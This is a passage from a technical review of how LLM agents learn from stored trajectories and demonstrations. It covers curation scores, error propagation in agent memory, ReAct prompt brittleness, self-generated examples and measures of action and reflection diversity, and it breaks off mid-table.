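The other method scores individual trajectories by what happened when the agent used them. For a trajectory $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be the set of tasks in which the program retrieved it. Let $o_i$ be 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $f_i(\tau)$ be the number of times the program retrieved $\tau$ during that task. The score is

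$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} f_i(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the program retrieved a trajectory four times in a task that succeeded, once in a task that failed and five times in another that succeeded. Its score is $(4 + 0 + 5)/(4 + 1 + 5) = 0.9$. A plain success rate would be 0.67, but the failed task counts for less in this score because the program retrieved the trajectory only once in it. The program relies on a trajectory's score only after retrieving it in at least three tasks. For each training task, the program then gathers the successful trajectories from all five pools and keeps the one with the highest $Q$.

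$Q$ measures association, so a trajectory can score well just because the program retrieves it for easy tasks. Choosing between trajectories that solved the same training task limits this problem, since the program will tend to retrieve them for similar tasks later. Failures may still carry extra weight in $Q$, because a failing agent often continues until it runs out of steps, which gives the program more occasions to retrieve a trajectory.

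### How much the agents improved

Sarukkai and colleagues ran most of their tests with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The Wordcraft figure for both curation methods comes from their conference poster, which differs slightly from the paper in some other numbers.

| Agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Traj-Bootstrap | 89% | 79% | 64% |
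| Traj-Bootstrap with both curation methods | 93% | 82% | 68% |

The improvement was largest on ALFWorld, where every task follows one of six templates and a past success is often nearly a worked solution to the next task. Database questions probably have less in common with each other, which would explain the smaller gain there.

On Wordcraft, scoring trajectories without copying pools gave 72%, better than doing both. Copying makes the pools more alike, so it may leave fewer distinct trajectories to choose from. The difference could also be due to chance.

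Using a stronger model also raises the score. With only the starting examples, gpt-4o solved 88% of ALFWorld games. The smaller model did about as well with plain Traj-Bootstrap, since its one-point lead amounts to about one game out of 134. Its five-point lead with both curation methods is more convincing. By the poster's estimate, using the small model with its pool instead of gpt-4o would save over $500,000 across a million tasks, or about 50 cents a task.

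A third option is to let the original agent try each game four times and count the game as solved if any attempt succeeds. According to the poster, this added 21 points, while the curated pool added 20 with a single attempt. Four independent attempts, each with a 73% chance of success, would have solved more than 99% of the games. The agent solved about 94%, which suggests that it kept failing at the same few games.

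Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of ALFWorld's roughly 3,500 training tasks. The last 2,600 or so added little, probably because the pool already had a good match for most common situations. The agent also saves only its successes, so if it always fails at some kind of task, the pool never gains an example of it.

Repeated runs of the same procedure also varied widely. A researcher can average several runs, but a company that deploys one agent depends on a single run, which may be a poor one. Running five pools and replacing the worst reduces that risk but takes roughly five times as many practice attempts.

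Plain trajectory memory still helps newer models. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave three open-weight models 500 practice episodes on each of ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, then froze the memory and tested them on new tasks. Retrieving past trajectories beat ReAct in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 5 to 23 points. On ALFWorld, the score rose from 72.7% to 96.0% with Gemma-4-31B, from 70.4% to 84.4% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 29.3% to 41.6% with Llama-4-Scout. This memory was simpler than Traj-Bootstrap's and kept failed runs as well as successful ones.

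### When success is too crude a signal

A successful trajectory can still contain wasted steps, and the agent might have succeeded without the examples it retrieved. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, address both problems with a method called TQG-Exp. It gives each trajectory a loss, where lower is better:

$$L = (1 - y) + (1 - q), \qquad q = \exp\!\big(-(d + v + c + h)\big).$$

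Here $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $q$ measures how cleanly the agent worked. The four penalties cover excess length compared with other attempts at the same task ($d$), the share of invalid actions ($v$), repeated loops of actions ($c$) and how early the first error came ($h$). A flawless success has a loss of 0. A ten-step success of ordinary length with one invalid command at step 5 has $v = 0.1$ and $h = 1 - 5/10 = 0.5$, so $q$ is about 0.55 and the loss about 0.45. A method that records only outcomes would treat this run and a flawless one as equally good.

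To find out whether a memory helped, the program runs the agent on the same practice task with and without retrieved experience and attributes the difference in loss to the memory. This requires extra runs, but it comes much closer than $Q$ to measuring what the memory contributed.

Zhang and colleagues store mostly written guidance, so their results are only indirect evidence about $Q$, but they show that outcome scores can hurt performance. In one set of ALFWorld tests, the agent used written guidance without any example trajectories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 91% of games in familiar rooms when the full loss guided learning, and 79% when only success or failure did. It solved 85% when it ignored the scores and retrieved by similarity, so using outcome scores alone was worse than using none. With Qwen3.5-Flash, using them alone was slightly better than using none.

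Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong agent succeeds so often that nearly every memory looks good, and the scores barely distinguish one from another. Sarukkai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Scoring trajectories by outcome helped noticeably on Wordcraft, where gpt-4o-mini still failed more than a third of the time.

Adding successful trajectories to the written guidance raised DeepSeek's score from 91% to 96% in familiar rooms, but only from 90% to 91% in new ones. Rereading whole trajectories takes many tokens, however. MemRL, which stores complete trajectories and learns which ones to retrieve, used about 114,000 tokens per game in familiar rooms, compared with 38,000 for TQG-Exp and 27,000 for the agent without memory.

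### Agents copy what they retrieve

Traj-Bootstrap works because a model tends to imitate its examples, which becomes a problem when the examples are wrong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver predicts the path a self-driving car should take. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack, if any, in network traffic from connected devices.

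Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the task in the retrieved record, and how similar the agent's output was to the recorded output. For EHRAgent, they used a tool for detecting plagiarized code to compare outputs. The two similarities rose together, a pattern they call experience-following. By itself, this is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

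Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a more direct test by holding the task fixed. They collected ten earlier attempts at each of a set of programming problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, then had Qwen-3.5-9B try the same problems with and without those attempts in its context. The share of its new programs that matched one of the ten in structure rose from 16.3% without the attempts to 34.3% with them. The model also reproduced the lowest-scoring attempt more often, at a rate of 3.1% instead of 0.7%, which was a larger increase than for the highest-scoring one.

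Labeling earlier attempts did little to stop the model from repeating them. When Kwon and colleagues showed it ten attempts with their true test scores, 30.5% of its new programs matched one of the ten. Marking every attempt as a complete failure lowered the figure only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different approach left it at about 30%. The position of an attempt mattered much more. Moving the best one to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

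A warning label may not stop an agent from repeating a failure, which is a good reason to store only successes, as Traj-Bootstrap does. But the copying test used a small model that was retrying the same problem, where copying is easiest. When the model saw attempts from a different problem, the matching rate dropped to about 13%, lower than with no memory. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, trajectory memory also helped even though it included failed runs.

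### How errors spread

If an agent copies a mistake and the program saves the result, the store contains the mistake twice, and later tasks are more likely to retrieve it. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To see how much it matters, they compared four rules for adding records, starting each agent with the same 100 to 180 examples.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
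|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what an automatic check accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what is correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything was the worst rule for all three agents, although the difference on network attacks was too small to mean much. EHRAgent ended up with 2,411 records and did worse than with its original 100. For the last rule, Xiong and colleagues simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing outputs with the known answers. For AgentDriver, they accepted paths within a fixed average distance of the true one.

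The automatic checks varied in usefulness. EHRAgent's check was the model's own signal that it had finished the task, yet it nearly doubled the agent's accuracy. For AgentDriver, a language model judged whether each path was acceptable, and the agent did worse than it would have with only its 180 original examples.

To separate the effect of errors from other effects of a growing store, Xiong and colleagues repeated the AgentDriver runs with the same retrieved records, but replaced the agent's earlier prediction in each record with the true path. The agent did better with the true paths from the start. The gap widened over time when the program had added everything or relied on the automatic judge. Under the strict rule the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the true paths.

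Fixed stores are also vulnerable to noise. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to AgentDriver's original examples, performance fell quickly within the first 500 tasks, even though the program added no new records.

Deleting a bad record may come too late if the agent has already acted on it. Wang and colleagues describe a version of this problem, which they call error reproduction, in agents that also write lessons. Suppose a lesson tells the agent to search every cabinet first, and the agent does so on its way to a success. If the lesson is later deleted, the trajectory remains, and a model that reads it could write the same lesson again. They found that runs that had used lessons linked to lower success produced a higher share of such lessons, but they do not treat this as proof that one caused the other.

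### Records that look relevant but do not help

Some records are poor examples even though the program retrieves them for apparently similar tasks. The agent's output ends up looking quite different from the record, so it gains little from having seen it. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Their remedy, history-based deletion, judges a record by the tasks that retrieved it, much as $Q$ does. If the program has retrieved record $i$ in $n_i$ tasks, and $u_m$ is the evaluator's score for the $m$-th of them, it deletes the record when

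$$n_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i} u_m \le \beta.$$

For EHRAgent with the strict evaluator, $n$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.7. If the program retrieves a record for six tasks and four succeed, the record averages 0.67 and is deleted. This is a demanding standard for an agent that solves about 39% of its tasks, but many records remain because the program rarely retrieves them.

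A simpler rule, periodic deletion, removes records that the program has rarely or never retrieved over the last few hundred tasks. Xiong and colleagues also combined the two rules. Their printed formula would delete only records that fail both tests, but the resulting stores are so small that failing either test must have been enough. The table gives each agent's success rate under strict addition, with the final number of records in brackets.

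| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Most records were evidently unnecessary, since periodic deletion removed 60% to 83% of them and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. History-based deletion improved all three agents, two by about 4 points and the third by about 1.

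To check whether history-based deletion was removing misaligned records, Xiong and colleagues compared the deleted records with those that were kept. Both groups had been retrieved for tasks about equally similar to their own, but the agent's outputs had resembled the deleted records much less. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out another. If the tasks similar to a record are all hard, the record will have a low average score even if it is the best example available for them, and deleting it could make those tasks harder still.

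Deletion also depends on how accurate the evaluator is. When the automatic check replaced the strict one, history-based deletion lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. It removed useful records because the check had misjudged the tasks that used them.

Xiong and colleagues also tried conditions closer to real use. They sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the kind of work changed abruptly. The agents did about as well as with mixed tasks. For EHRAgent, the combined rule did better than history-based deletion alone, probably because it also removed records from the previous kind of work. They also limited EHRAgent's memory to 100 records, its original size. With strict addition and deletion, it still did much better than with the original examples.

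## How much still depends on demonstrations picked by people?

ExpeL and Traj-Bootstrap both improve through practice, but each began with examples that people supplied. People can write a handful of these examples once if an agent needs them only to get started, but they have to keep writing more if it needs them for every new kind of task.

### Where ExpeL uses them

Zhao and colleagues took their demonstrations from ReAct and Reflexion and added one more for WebShop. These demonstrations stay in the prompt for every practice attempt, including the retries. The model also gets up to two examples of how to write a reflection.

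ExpeL's pseudocode also places the demonstrations in the agent's experience pool before the first practice task, so the agent may later retrieve them instead of its own successes. ExpeL practiced on 67 ALFWorld games at a time, which would produce about 36 successes at the 54% success rate that Reflexion reached after three retries. If the pool also held three human examples for each of the six task types, people would have supplied about a third of the stored successes. The agent's own successes can replace the hand-picked examples at test time, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

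ExpeL depends on people mainly while it gathers experience, when hand-picked demonstrations help the agent get its first successes. The exception is FEVER, where the agent had no successes of its own and relied on three fixed demonstrations.

Sarukkai and colleagues started Traj-Bootstrap's ALFWorld pools with 18 trajectories from ExpeL, three for each task type. These are very likely the ones Yao and colleagues wrote for ReAct in 2022. The ALFWorld results for ExpeL and Traj-Bootstrap are therefore not independent evidence of how little human help an agent needs.

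The examples mattered even more because Traj-Bootstrap's prompt for ALFWorld did not list the available commands, so the agent could learn them only from the examples. With an empty pool, it would have had to guess the wording of every command.

### Starting with an empty pool

Sarukkai and colleagues ran two versions of Traj-Bootstrap on Wordcraft, a crafting game. One began with a few human examples and the other with none. Both improved as they collected successes, but the one that started with none was still behind after 4,000 training tasks. The paper gives the number of human examples as four in one place and five in another.

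It is surprising that so few human examples still mattered so late, because an agent that solves more than half of 4,000 tasks collects over 2,000 trajectories of its own, and four or five more would hardly change what the program retrieves. Sarukkai and colleagues suggest that the human examples shaped how the agent reasoned and acted early on, which improved the trajectories it collected. Another possibility is that an agent without examples first succeeds at the easiest tasks and fills its pool with solutions that are little use for harder ones.

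This single test used one benchmark and one model, gpt-4o-mini. A stronger model would succeed more often without examples, so it might close the gap. The gap could be much larger on ALFWorld, unless someone gave the agent the commands another way.

An agent without demonstrations may still depend heavily on a person who knows the task, because people can also put their knowledge into instructions. InterCode's designers built an agent for their database benchmark with a carefully written prompt and no demonstrations. It solved 73% of the tasks, close to the 75% that Sarukkai and colleagues' agent solved with ten human examples. When the designers also told their agent which parts of the database were relevant, it solved 84%, slightly more than Traj-Bootstrap did with both of its curation methods.

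### What happened when the examples did not match

ReAct's demonstrations worked partly because a person had matched them to each type of task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, spring 2024) tested how much this matching mattered by changing the examples in the ALFWorld prompt while keeping the games the same.

One version of the examples replaced 36 names with synonyms, so that a microwave became an oven and a stoveburner became a hob. In another, the agent went straight to the right place without searching. Other versions replaced one or both examples with examples of a different task type, or showed one example of each of the six types.

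| Model | Matching examples | Synonyms | No searching | One mismatched | Both mismatched | One of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 1.6% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 47.6% | 39.5% | 17.9% | 5.2% | too long |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 13.3% | 50% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 43.3% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

With two mismatched examples, every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%, even though the examples showed the same simulator and many of the same commands. Examples from a closely related task also lowered success. When they showed an agent putting away one object and the game asked for two, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

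The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games in each condition. In the last column, the three models that could fit all six examples into their context did about as well as they did with two matching ones, so they could pick out the useful example from a mixed set. However, Verma and colleagues always placed the matching example last, where it worked best.

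Flawed demonstrations could still work well. In one version, the examples included two invalid commands and no helpful thoughts about what to do next. All three GPT models scored higher with these examples, with GPT-4 gaining 27 points, while Claude lost only 3 points. This is encouraging for agents that learn from their own trajectories, which tend to be messy.

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct places a heavy burden on whoever writes the prompt, because each kind of task needs its own examples. One person can manage this for six kinds of household chore, but an office assistant may face hundreds of kinds of task. Retrieval removes much of this burden by finding a matching example automatically, if the pool contains one. The collapse with mismatched examples also helps explain why ExpeL gained so little from successes picked at random.

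These models are now old, and the baseline scores were poor even for their time. The results show how fragile the method was when researchers built ExpeL, but provide little evidence about current models.

### Letting a model write the demonstrations

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a model produce the demonstrations itself. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps for tasks such as sending email, splitting bills or managing a music library. AppWorld comes with practice tasks and a program that checks the outcome, but few worked solutions.

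Their procedure goes through the unsolved practice tasks in rounds. For each task, the program finds the most similar task that the agent has already solved and shows the agent the trajectory from that task as a demonstration. If the agent's attempt passes the check, the program adds it to the pool of demonstrations. Otherwise, the agent tries again in the next round, when the pool may hold a better example. GPT-4o solved 141 of the 147 practice tasks this way.

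The procedure resembles Traj-Bootstrap, except that it retries the tasks it failed. Its listed inputs are the tasks, the agent, the checker, a rule for choosing demonstrations and a number of rounds, with no trajectories from people. This is feasible on AppWorld because GPT-4o could solve about a third of the test tasks without demonstrations. An agent that initially solved almost no tasks would have almost no successful trajectories to use as demonstrations.

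Gupta and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 168 new tasks. The tasks come in groups of three variations on one scenario, so robustness can be measured as the share of scenarios in which the agent solves all three. Reliability is the share of tasks the agent solves on repeated runs.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved | Reliability | Robustness | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
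| One fixed, written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One of the model's own, at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One of the model's own, most similar | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two of the model's own, chosen together | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

The method chooses two trajectories that together cover the parts of the new task, because the two closest matches may both cover the same part. It beat the fixed human example by 20.8 points on reliability and 23.2 on robustness. Part of that advantage comes from showing two trajectories instead of one. When both approaches used a single trajectory, the method still led by 16.6 and 14.2 points.

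Even with a random trajectory from the model as its example, the agent solved about 14 more tasks (8 percentage points) than with the human example. The human example was a simplified solution, while the model's trajectories showed what actually happens when an agent uses these apps. But Gupta and colleagues tried only one human example, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

The selected trajectories also helped on a harder set of tasks, which involved apps that none of the practice tasks used. The agent solved 38.7% of these tasks with two selected trajectories and 33.6% with the fixed human example. A stronger model can also write demonstrations for a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o's trajectories and some short excerpts from them than with the human example.

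Each additional trajectory in the prompt added about 100,000 tokens per task, because the program sends the whole prompt to the model again at every step. For a task of about 12 steps, that works out to roughly 8,000 tokens per trajectory. Showing two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost by 40%.

To save tokens, Gupta and colleagues also tried excerpts. After each step, the program compares the agent's latest thought with thoughts in the pool and adds up to two close matches to the end of the prompt, each with its action, its result and the step that followed. The program removes the excerpts after one step, so they use very few tokens. They generally helped, but with the best pair of trajectories, the agent solved 65.8% of tasks with or without them.

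In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise choose new demonstrations at every step. They argue that a demonstration mixes knowledge that applies to the new task with details that don't, and that an agent may act on the wrong part. To reduce this risk, a small language model describes the useful knowledge in each stored trajectory and the knowledge the agent seems to need now. The program then picks the trajectories whose descriptions best match that need. With GPT-3.5, this raised ReAct's score from 32.1% to 41.4% on HotpotQA and from 57.5% to 67.9% on ALFWorld.

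Those results show that the choice of examples matters, but they don't establish that misleading details were the problem, because a method that only found more relevant examples would improve the scores too. DICE depends on people in the same way as ExpeL, because it fills its pool with the successes of an existing agent such as ReAct, which works from hand-picked demonstrations.

### Do the models of 2026 still need demonstrations?

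Worked examples help strong models little on questions with a single answer. *ReAct* was published when such examples clearly improved a model's reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found no such improvement in recent strong models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The examples mainly got the models to present answers in the expected format. Some of the apparent benefit in earlier tests came from scoring software that scored answers too low when the prompt had no examples.

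Classification shows a similar difference between strong and weak models. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%, and by nearly 4% on more subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but the examples lowered its score by about 4% on one set of questions.

These tests leave out much of what makes an agent's work difficult, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while an agent has to learn how an unfamiliar website or program behaves. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem. Each square of a hidden grid holds a fruit, and the model reads the names of the fruits along a random walk through the grid. It then has to say which fruit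 lies two squares to the right of another. Small Qwen3 models did better after seeing solved examples from other grids, where the fruits were in different places, so the answers could not simply be copied.

To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues looked for the grid in the models' internal activity. A simple decoder could recover the layout about equally well with and without demonstrations. Erasing that information hurt performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the models formed a map in either case but relied on it more when the demonstrations showed how other maps had been used. The researchers caution that shortcuts, such as ruling out certain fruits, also contributed to the gains.

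More demonstrations also improved results on Mind2Web, where the model chooses actions on real web pages, even when every demonstration came from a different website. Verma and colleagues saw results collapse with mismatched examples, but an example from elsewhere can be better than none and still much worse than a close match. Matsutani and colleagues compared examples from other websites with no examples, while Verma and colleagues compared mismatched examples with matching ones.

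Demonstrations can also supply information that no model could have in advance. For example, an employee might ask an agent to submit a reimbursement claim without saying which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before submitting. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) makes the same point about templates, file names and other workplace conventions. Spelling out these details can take as long as doing the job, so users leave them out and the agent may fill the gaps differently each time.

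UI-Mate is a 27-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through its screen. The Tencent team trained it to use demonstrations. A program first divides each demonstration into subtasks, with a goal for each and a way to tell when it is complete. The agent sees all the goals but detailed steps only for the current subtask. If those steps don't fit what is on the screen, it is supposed to act on what the screen shows instead.

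On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. These gains are large, but each demonstration showed a successful run of the same task the agent then attempted, and the agent still did not fully complete almost two-thirds of the office tasks. The scores therefore measure how well the agent can follow a procedure, not how much it would gain from a demonstration of a similar task.

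Most of the evidence for larger models comes from *Work2Skill* (2026), in which volunteers or staff completed 350 computer tasks while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. A model then turned each recording into instructions that left out details specific to the example. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller Qwen models attempted the same tasks with and without these instructions. With them, the average score rose by 4.7 to 10.5 points on 64 personal and office tasks and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on 286 tasks from OSWorld.

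Human demonstrations still helped all four models, including the two large ones. But as with UI-Mate, the main test covered tasks that a person had already demonstrated, which favors the method. The instructions also summarized the recording, so the gains don't show what a model would do with the full trajectory in its context.

None of these experiments repeats ExpeL's practice stage with a 2026 model and no demonstrations. The results on AppWorld suggest that practice without demonstrations would work wherever the model can already solve some tasks and a program can check the outcome. A person's demonstration is harder to replace when the right procedure depends on an unwritten preference. For example, an agent could practice submitting many reimbursement claims without learning which receipts its employer wants, unless the program that checks the claims already tests for those receipts.

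## Do fixed examples narrow what an agent tries?

Demonstrations help an agent get its first successes, but they may also limit which solutions it finds afterwards. Suppose both examples in the prompt show an agent opening every cabinet before it looks anywhere else. An agent that imitates them while looking for a pan will also start with the cabinets. If it eventually finds the pan, the program saves the run and retrieves it as an example the next time the agent needs a pan. After hundreds of tasks, every success in the pool could use the same search order.

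This argument has five steps, and some have much better support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Models imitate what is in their context | Direct. Kwon and colleagues found that seeing earlier attempts doubled the share of a small model's programs that matched one of them |
| Fixed examples show few ways to solve a task | True by design. ReAct's prompt for ALFWorld contains two trajectories |
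| The agent's attempts resemble the examples | Indirect. Verma and colleagues showed that success depends on matching examples, but did not measure resemblance |
| The experience pool inherits the resemblance | Indirect. On Wordcraft, Traj-Bootstrap's starting examples still affected success after 4,000 tasks |
| Retrieval reinforces the resemblance | Direct for mistakes, which Xiong and colleagues saw spread through an agent's memory, but not for narrow habits |

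A direct test would start several agents with different examples, let each build its own pool, and compare how much the trajectories in each pool vary. None of the studies described here did that. Sarukkai and colleagues came close by running Wordcraft agents with and without human examples, but they compared only success rates.

Verma and colleagues tested ALFWorld examples that contain no searching, but their results are only weak evidence on whether fixed examples narrow what an agent tries. If agents copy the way their examples search, these examples should lower the success rate. Three of the four models did worse with them, but GPT-4 did much better, and nobody measured how widely the agents searched.

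### Four kinds of variety

Papers use "diversity" for at least four things: the actions an agent takes, its complete trajectories, the examples it retrieves and the reflections it writes. An agent can have one kind of diversity without the others. For example, it might diagnose a failure differently in three reflections but open the same cabinet after each one.

A common measure for actions is entropy,

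$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of steps on which the agent took action $a$. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and highest if it uses every action equally often. For trajectories, researchers can count the distinct sequences of actions and divide by the number of runs.

Reflections are harder to compare because two differently worded notes may make the same point. Researchers usually compute an embedding $e_i$ of each reflection and take the mean pairwise cosine distance:

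$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

Three reflections form three pairs. If the distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, then $D = 0.30/3 = 0.10$. The same formula works for a set of retrieved examples.

An average can hide a lot of repetition. If nine of ten reflections are identical and the tenth is at a distance of 0.5 from the rest, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so $D$ is again 0.10. *Honest Lying* (2026) counts repeats instead, and calls an agent's reflective memory frozen if at least half of the reflections after the first are near-copies of earlier ones. These ten reflections would easily meet that threshold.

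A high $D$ also does not guarantee quality, because a reflection about the wrong object can raise it as much as a clever new diagnosis. *Honest Lying* checks for this problem by classing a reflection as confabulated if it fails to mention the task's object.

### Repeated actions

In research on decision-making, exploration means trying something to find out what happens, and exploitation means relying on what has already worked. Kim and Hwang (2025) argue in *CoEx* that demonstrations of successful trajectories push agents toward exploitation, a tendency they call exploitation bias. They base the claim on earlier studies in which language models explored poorly when they had to learn from their context. Exploring well can take a long series of actions, which they think a model has trouble learning from step-by-step examples.

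Kim and Hwang's remedy is to plan at a higher level. In CoEx, a planner chooses subgoals, such as investigating a trap door, and a separate actor works out the individual steps. After each subgoal, the program updates a record of places, objects and facts for the planner to use. They tested CoEx with GPT-4o-mini on 20 text adventures from the Jericho collection, where players learn much of what they need by looking around. CoEx solved five games and made 55.5% of the possible progress on average, compared with two games and 36.4% for ReAct.

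These results show that the whole design helps, but they don't isolate the effect of exploitation bias. CoEx changes both the planning and the memory, and its actor still follows demonstrations, though they are cut into shorter pieces. A test of the bias would keep the agent the same and change only its examples.

*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition directly. GPT-4o-mini searched for objects in simulated homes, with a different room layout and target location in each run. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, and the entropy of its actions was 1.94. The paper's own agent estimates where the object is likely to be, revises the estimate after each observation, and checks the place that should reduce its uncertainty most. Of its action sequences, 50% were distinct, and the entropy of its actions was 3.11.

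Bae and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on expert trajectories and tested it in homes with similar layouts but different object locations. In 84.5% of searches, the model visited the rooms in an order it had seen in training. A systematic sweep is sensible when the object could be anywhere, but it becomes a problem when the agent sticks to the order despite what it has observed. More than half of the failures came from searches that followed a training order. The experiment did not vary the examples in a prompt, so it doesn't measure how much repetition such examples cause.

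Agents also repeat themselves when they have no examples at all. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, counted how often an agent in a text game took the same action after the same observation. These are the totals across all tasks with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Agent | TextWorld | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (no examples) | 612 | 2,551 | 811 |
| ReAct | 656 | 2,466 | 801 |
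| DORA | 185 | 1,234 | 111 |

The zero-shot agent had no demonstrations to copy, yet it looped about as often as ReAct. Each agent escaped at most about 2% of its loops, where escaping means reaching a new state within three steps. At least for this small model, removing the examples would not stop the repetition.

DORA reduces loops by making the model consider several actions together. When the model decides to explore, it lists 20 candidate actions. The program discards any that the agent has already tried in the same situation, then chooses among the rest, favoring those to which the model assigns a high and even probability. On TextWorld, a set of cooking games, DORA's average score was 50%, compared with 23% for ReAct and 41% for the zero-shot agent. On ALFWorld, DORA cut the number of loops by 86% but succeeded in only one of 36 attempts (2.8%), evidently because breaking out of a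 loop does little good if the model can't work out what to do next.

When Gurjar and colleagues had DORA pick from its candidates at random, it did worse than the zero-shot agent. They also tried raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, and the TextWorld score fell from 39% at a temperature of 0 to 14% at 1 and 0% at 1.5. Random wording often produces either the same action in other words or a command the game can't interpret.

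The agent's own history can also act as a set of examples. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this in Manus, a commercial agent that Ji's team built. While reviewing a batch of 20 résumés, Manus often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them, which led it to drift from the task, overgeneralize or sometimes make things up. The team responded by adding small variations to how the program records actions and observations, such as different templates, phrasing or order.

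Ji gives no measurements, so the report is useful mainly as a description of what developers see in practice. It also points to the agent's own earlier actions as a source of repetition, whereas the original argument was about fixed demonstrations. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, so late in a task the agent's actions would far outnumber two fixed demonstrations, and replacing the demonstrations might make little difference.

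The same essay recommends leaving failed actions in the context, because the resulting errors make the model less likely to try them again. In the copying test by Kwon and colleagues, failure labels did little to stop a model from repeating earlier attempts. But that model was given only finished programs and their scores, whereas in Manus an error message immediately follows the failed action and may explain what went wrong.

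### Repeated reflections

Varied reflections give an agent more chances to find the real cause of a failure. Suppose each diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right. Three independent diagnoses then have a $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ chance of including the real cause. If the agent repeats the same diagnosis three times, the chance stays at 30%, however many attempts it makes.

Reflections can be repetitive. In *Enhancing Language Model Agents Using Diversity of Thoughts*, Lingam, Omidvar Tehrani and colleagues (2025) examined reflections generated by Reflexion and LATS, a method that searches a tree of possible attempts. They had GPT-4o group similar reflections and checked a sample by hand. On five HumanEval problems, 363 reflections included only 44 distinct ones.

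The Diversity of Thoughts (DoT) method changes how the agent reflects. After a failed attempt, DoT prompts the model once for several different reflections, with the earlier ones in its context. The agent writes a new program for each reflection and tests it. If every program fails, DoT picks one at random, favoring those with better scores, and starts another round from it.

DoT-bank adds memory across tasks. After the agent has worked through the benchmark, it retries each problem it failed, with a trajectory from a similar problem it solved as an example. The agent produced this trajectory itself, so nobody has to write the example.

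Lingam and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between reflections on the same problem. A lower figure means more variety. The second benchmark in the table has 40 hard programming problems from LeetCode.

| | Reflexion | LATS | DoT | DoT-bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-70B: similarity | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-70B: solved | 87.2% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
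| LeetCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet: similarity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
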